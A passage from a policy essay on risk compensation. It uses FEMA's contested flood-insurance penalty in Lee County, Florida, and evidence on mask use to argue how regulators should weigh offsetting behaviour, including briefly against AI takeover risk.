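Companies and politicians may also lobby to remove the conditions. In spring 2024, FEMA announced that it would end the flood discount for 125,000 property owners in Lee County, Florida, because people rebuilding after Hurricane Ian had been avoiding the agency's rules (Frank 2024, *FEMA stuns Florida with pricey hurricane penalty*). Members of Congress objected in a letter dated 3 April (Office of Rep. Donalds 2024). The next day, FEMA paused the decision for 30 days (Bradbury 2024, *Cape counters rating eliminating flood insurance discounts*). It later gave five communities until 18 November to correct their violations.

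WGCU (2024) reported that the county eventually kept its discount, but the town of Fort Myers Beach lost its own and went on probation. A county official thanked residents for getting permits for their storm repairs, which suggests the threat had some effect. Pressure delayed and narrowed the penalty but didn't remove it. A regulator that halted a leading AI model would face similar pressure from a company with far more money than a Florida town. Legislators could make the halt automatic after certain incidents, so that officials would have to justify lifting it rather than imposing it.

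The most serious objection is that trying to reduce the offset can delay a useful defence. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* recounts that, early in the pandemic, some people worried that masks would give wearers a false sense of security. Later evidence, including *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, suggested that any offset was at most partial, so withholding masks for that reason would have needlessly left people exposed. Delay saves lives only if the offset ratio is above 1. If a defence would prevent 40 deaths a year and riskier behaviour would offset half of that, each year of delay leads to 20 more deaths.

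The total offset can exceed 1 if faster development also makes AI takeover more likely. Even then, protecting hospitals and limiting the pace of development is a better option for a government than leaving hospitals exposed. If it can't get such a limit passed, it has to weigh the safety of patients, whom it knows how to protect, against a rise in takeover risk that nobody can yet measure.
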